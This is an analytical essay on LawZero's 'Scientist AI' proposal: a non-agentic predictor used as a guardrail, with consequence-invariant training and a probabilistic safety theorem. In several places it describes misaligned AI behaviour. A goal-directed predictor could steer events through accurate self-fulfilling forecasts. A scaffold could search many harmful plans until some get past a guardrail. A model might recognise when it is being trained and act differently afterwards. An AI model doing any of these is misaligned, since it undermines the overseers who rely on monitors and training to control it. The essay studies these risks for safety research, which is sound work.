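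A scaffold decides what to do with the answer. It can release the 60%, withhold it or look for more information. Before releasing an answer, it uses the Predictor as a guardrail, asking how much the release would raise the chance of a harm that the developers have specified. Here the harm might be that the patient stops her prescribed medicine and ends up in hospital. The guardrail compares the log-odds of the harm with and without the answer:

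ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)),

where p₁ is the probability of harm if the scaffold releases the answer and p₀ the probability if it doesn't. If the answer would raise the risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, the difference is about 0.69. With a limit of 0.5, the patient would get no answer.

The scaffold also checks whether a forecast will still be right after people have read it. If several forecasts would still be right, as with the bank that could survive or fail, the scaffold must choose between them using written criteria, such as the lowest predicted harm.

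The design depends on the network learning what "true" means, which is not guaranteed. Most subjects offer few direct measurements, so the network might learn that "X is true" means "reputable people say X". In 1980 such a predictor would have blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, as most doctors did, rather than bacteria. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn the correct meaning because a single fact can explain what many people say, in different languages and contexts, more simply than separate explanations of each statement. That is plausible, but a widely shared mistake can also explain many statements at once. They treat their expectation as an assumption and suggest testing it with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. They also specify what contextualization must achieve but don't provide a program that does it.

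### Training that ignores consequences

The design's central rule is that training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that developers may not favour one version of the Predictor over another because of the actual, expected or desired effects of its answers. The rule covers the training score, how each update changes the network, and the choice of which saved version to keep.

| Practice | Allowed? | Reason |
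|---|---|---|
| Scoring predictions about data that already exist | Yes | The answers can't change the data |
| Rewarding answers that human raters like | No | Approval is an effect of the answer |
| Rewarding a system for completing tasks in the world | No | It learns to produce results |
| Keeping the version whose published forecasts came true most often | No | Publication may have helped them come true |
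| Asking what would happen if somebody took an action | Yes | Predicting an effect is different from earning a reward for it |
| Adding later events to the next version's data | Yes | They enter as ordinary records |

The rule therefore excludes most of the methods that turned text predictors into assistants and agents, but it may not exclude all reinforcement learning. Rewarding a correct answer to a fixed arithmetic problem would not obviously break the rule, because the model's answer can't change which answer is correct.

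Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition, based on swapping equally likely futures. They illustrate it with a counter that moves one step left or right each turn. If the published forecast for a step to the right is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the actual probability. A predictor with a goal could therefore steer the counter to +10 by forecasting 70% when the counter was left of +10 and 30% when it was right of it. Every forecast would be accurate, so a test of accuracy would not detect the steering.

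Left and right are interchangeable in this example, so a consequence-invariant predictor must treat them alike. If it forecasts 70% at +5, it must forecast 30% at −5. Steering to +10 would require 70% in both places, so the predictor can't do it. It could still drive the counter to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries a situation has, and a bank's failure, for example, isn't obviously the mirror image of its survival. Bengio and colleagues leave the question of how many symmetries there are for later work.

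Even a well-trained network will make some lopsided errors, so the definition applies to the training process. Training must be as likely to turn network A into network B as to turn A's mirror image into B's mirror image. This is hard to check from the finished network's answers, so developers would have to establish it from the design of the training.

### The safety bound

Training involves chance, so even a good training method might occasionally produce a predictor that does harm. The main theorem in the safety case limits how often this can happen. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering at all. At any point in training,

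P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

To define R_shell, Bengio and colleagues imagine all the networks that could exist before training and sort them into bands with similar scores on the training objective. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous networks within a band. Training makes a network better at nearly everything, including skills that a dangerous predictor would need. Comparing only networks with similar scores separates this general improvement from a drift towards danger.

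The overall chance of danger can't exceed C_bad × R_shell, because it is an average over the bands and the chance in each band can't exceed that product.

In an invented example, at most one network in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 1, and the theorem would guarantee nothing, since every probability is at most 1.

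Thirty rounds of selection that each double the dangerous share would increase it about a billionfold, and reinforcement learning can involve many thousands of updates. By contrast, training eight predictors separately and keeping the one that customers prefer breaks the rule but can make a dangerous result at most eight times as likely. The rule matters most inside the training loop, where small preferences can build up quickly.

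### The numbers nobody has measured

The theorem is sound, but its usefulness depends on two quantities that nobody can calculate directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell should be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 healthy users, or 10,000 in all, to harm them. If 1% of predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

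They present this figure only as an illustration. It is so tiny because it assumes independence, which the theorem does not. Suppose a predictor wrongly gives a low probability to the statement that emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmful. It could then approve all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If 1% of the predictors in some band shared that error, R_shell would be at least 1%, and the theorem could not guarantee a risk below that. Neural networks apply what they have learned to new cases, so a single error could easily spread. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, and that their estimate could fail if harmful errors were common among networks with similar scores.

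They argue that C_bad is small because training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so any increase in the share of such predictors would have to be accidental. This is a good reason to expect a smaller increase than reinforcement learning would produce, but it doesn't quantify the increase.

Bengio and colleagues propose looking for dangerous predictors among trained networks with similar scores. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small. A search that turned up none would prove little, because researchers would need about three billion random samples without a dangerous one to be 95% confident that fewer than one in a billion is dangerous.

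Readers who doubt the argument about C_bad can rely on a simpler result in the safety case. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the posterior, and a guardrail that used the exact posterior would be safe by assumption. The harder theorem is meant to cover the imperfect networks developers would use in practice.

Even the simpler result assumes that answers that are safe individually are also safe together. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, well below the guardrail's limit. If the effects add up, 1,000 answers will raise the log-odds by 10, which increases a one-in-a-million risk to about 2%. Developers would therefore need to limit the total risk as well as the risk from each answer.

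The definition of danger also relies on the posterior's estimate of harm, not on the actual harm. Recommending a poisonous chemical would not count as dangerous if nothing in the data suggests that it is poisonous.

The migraine pill example shows what else the safety case leaves out. If the company faked the trial well enough to leave no evidence, the Predictor would give the patient an honest but wrong answer. If the company asked which slogan would sell the most pills, it might get an honest and accurate answer, unless the guardrail blocked it. A program that kept asking for better slogans and publishing them would be an agent built on the Predictor. The theorem does not cover honest errors, deliberate misuse, such agents, users who try to trick the system, or groups of predictors that interact.

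LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety case, acknowledges most of these limits. It also says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of hidden goals, if the assumptions hold, but not of misuse, since a more accurate predictor would also help the company write better slogans.

### Who runs the experiments?

Many researchers doubt that a system can become very capable without running experiments, searching for information and learning from failure. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor doesn't have to do these things itself, because people or audited code can act and give it the results as new information.

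Suppose the trial was favourable either because the pill works or because the patients guessed who was getting it and felt better as a result. Repeating the same trial would probably give a favourable result in both cases. A trial with a convincing dummy pill would be favourable 80% of the time if the pill works and 5% if it doesn't. The Predictor can supply these probabilities, and a simple program can use them to pick the experiment that best separates the explanations. Neither needs a preference about whether the pill works.

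This arrangement should preserve most of the capability where experiments are slow. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a computer can check a candidate solution almost for free, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. In the approach it describes, scientists choose the experiments while the AI keeps reviewing its hypotheses against the results. Waiting a day for their choice adds little delay when a trial takes months.

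People can't keep up when each test takes a few seconds, as in programming, so code would have to choose. Some developers already automate the whole cycle. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes reasoning systems connected to automated laboratories. These systems generate hypotheses, run the experiments and start again with the results. Jaffe and Sherburn's tests suggest that dividing the work doesn't have to make such a system worse, but both the planner and the coder in those tests had learned to act.

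The Predictor would lose the training that rewards a system for recovering from its own mistakes, such as getting a project to succeed after a failed experiment. It could still use the failed experiment's results immediately, and its developers could include them in the next version's data. Better probabilities might make up for that lost training. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), current AI-scientist systems usually judge hypotheses by experimental scores or task-specific rules, without tracking how probable each hypothesis is. A system that tracked these probabilities well might need fewer experiments, but only a working Scientist AI could show whether that gain would outweigh the loss.

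The arrangement preserves less of the safety. A scaffold that repeatedly queries the predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal, and carries it out, is an agent, like Tallinn's loop around a tool. Putting the goal in ordinary code helps because an auditor can read it there, and nobody can reliably read a goal in a neural network's connections. But an auditor who reads the instruction "maximise bookings" still doesn't know that the best plan involves promising customers refunds they won't get.

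The guardrail is also more likely to fail when a scaffold searches through many plans. A guardrail that wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000 will almost always block a single harmful plan. But if a scaffold tries 100,000 harmful variations, about ten will get through, and the scaffold will pick one of them if they achieve the goal better than harmless plans do. This can happen even if the Predictor is honest and the programmer means well. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition of harm robust enough to withstand such a search would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

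Developers could reduce the risk by letting the scaffold compare only a few plans and by having people approve anything irreversible, which are precautions that other agents need too. Moving agency into the scaffold protects well against unintended goals, but only weakly against a goal that a person has chosen badly.

### Outside tests and older objections

The Explainer is useful only if the Predictor's probabilities are consistent with each other. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether those of seven existing language models already were. Potash asked each model for the probability of an event, such as a factory closing, then separately for the probability of each hidden cause and of the event given that cause. The separate answers should combine to give the first, as with the 60% for the migraine pill.

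The two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, were off by less than two percentage points on average. Three others, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had substantial inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions. Asking such a model repeatedly and averaging the answers would not remove them. Longer reasoning did not seem to help either, since the two most consistent models wrote the least.

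In a more awkward result for LawZero, the combined answer, which a model reached by reasoning through hidden causes, was closer to the truth than its direct answer in only 39–49% of cases, depending on the model. Two models also made an error that would matter to a guardrail. Asked for the success rate if a battery laboratory imposed slow charging on every battery, DeepSeek V4-Pro gave 67%, the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, even though it had answered every part of the calculation correctly. The right answer was 60.5%, because the technicians had mostly chosen slow charging for batteries from a better production line. GLM 5.3 made the same kind of mistake about fast charging.

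LawZero could fairly reply that none of these models was trained with its method, which penalises such conflicts. The comparisons also rest on only 95 test items. In LawZero's favour, Potash found that less consistent answers tended to be less accurate in every model, so a system could flag some of its unreliable answers without knowing the truth. But it would miss errors that were consistent with one another, including a false belief that had spread through all its explanations.

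Training on fixed data is a strong reply to Yudkowsky's older objection that even an oracle will seek information and try to improve itself. Training doesn't reward the network for obtaining more data or a faster computer, so it creates no incentive to seek them. The network could still develop such an aim by accident. Bengio and colleagues think this aim would either show up in the Explainer's reasons or require a coordinated pattern of errors that training penalises. They admit that the network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, which the Explainer would not reveal. The argument would then depend again on dangerous networks being rare.

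Branwen's economic argument is harder to answer, because a system that only predicts would still have to compete with agents. LawZero's answer is to sell the Predictor as a guardrail for agents. A company that already uses agents could add it without giving anything up, and it would work much faster than a human reviewer. This gives Scientist AI better commercial prospects than Karnofsky's tool had.

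Training Scientist AI to serve as a guardrail would be expensive. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He hoped a demonstration would persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading models.

False alarms could be just as serious. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A guardrail that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions will block about 10,000 harmless actions a day to stop at most ten harmful ones. Customers would soon want a looser limit. Blocking an action can also be dangerous, for example when a driverless car needs to brake. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and say that cases where it isn't need a separate analysis.

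### What LawZero has built

By December 2026 LawZero had a detailed design and a safety argument, but it does not appear to have published results from a trained Scientist AI. The safety case reports no experiments but proposes several, including searches for dangerous predictors and tests of whether a network distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X".

LawZero has also experimented on existing language models. In one study listed on its research page, researchers interfered with a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, by switching off some signals or adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from three families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. After seeing examples, they could also learn to tell the two kinds of interference apart.

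Developers sometimes switch off signals in this way during training, so the researchers suggest that a model might be able to recognise from changes in its internal signals that it is being trained. If so, how it behaves in training could be a poor guide to how it behaves afterwards. The finding is relevant to any guardrail that judges other models, but the research didn't test Scientist AI.

The organisation is small compared with the companies whose agents it wants to monitor. It started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article Be Giant published in November 2026. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported in July that the organisation had about 40 staff and hoped to have 100 within a year. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing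 resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components of the system at scale.

Patriquin reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, and that a complete alternative to ChatGPT or Claude is only a possibility for later. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant. These products would estimate the probability that another system's action will cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high. LawZero is also researching how to build agents around the Predictor, and those agents would need their own safety case.

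LawZero's early products may not fit the existing safety case either. The theorem applies to a network trained from scratch, and Bengio and colleagues specify that the Predictor should not start from a trained language model. Starting from one would be much cheaper, and they suggest doing so in experiments to see whether the new training makes a model safer and more accurate. But such a model has already learned to imitate people who flatter, scheme and try to stay alive. Dangerous networks could therefore be far more common at the start than they are among untrained networks, and LawZero would have to show by testing that its own training had removed the problem.
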